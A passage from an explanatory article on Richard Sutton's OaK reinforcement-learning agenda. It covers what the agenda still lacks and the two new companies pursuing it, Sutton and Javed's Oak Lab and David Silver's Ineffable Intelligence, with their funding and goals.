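Those experiments demonstrated the last four stages, but with features the researchers had chosen. The main gap is a lack of general methods for building useful features. When Sutton presented OaK, he said that he had plenty of ideas but no specific proposal for part of the loop, and that other parts had to wait for reliable continual learning in deep networks. Continual backpropagation, learned step sizes, and options and their models have worked on small problems. Nobody has shown the whole loop running in a large network, let alone producing bigger abstractions on each pass. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he and Javed have "a vision and inklings" of how to do all the steps.

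Two new companies intend to supply the missing evidence. Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026, after leaving Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that it will develop intelligence from experience instead of large data sets. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that the lab eventually wants to run a trillion-parameter agent on only 20 watts of power, with all its learning and planning done in real time. Javed says this is impossible with current hardware but thinks it could be possible in five to ten years. David Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, has far more money. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion and wants to reach superintelligence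 through reinforcement learning. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, describes its planned systems as "superlearners". Three of the six cofounders Kahn mentions worked with Silver on AlphaStar, so they know how useful human games can be. Neither company appears to have published any results by early October 2026. Javed expects Oak Lab's methods to do worse than existing ones before they do better, so its first results may not do much to settle the question.
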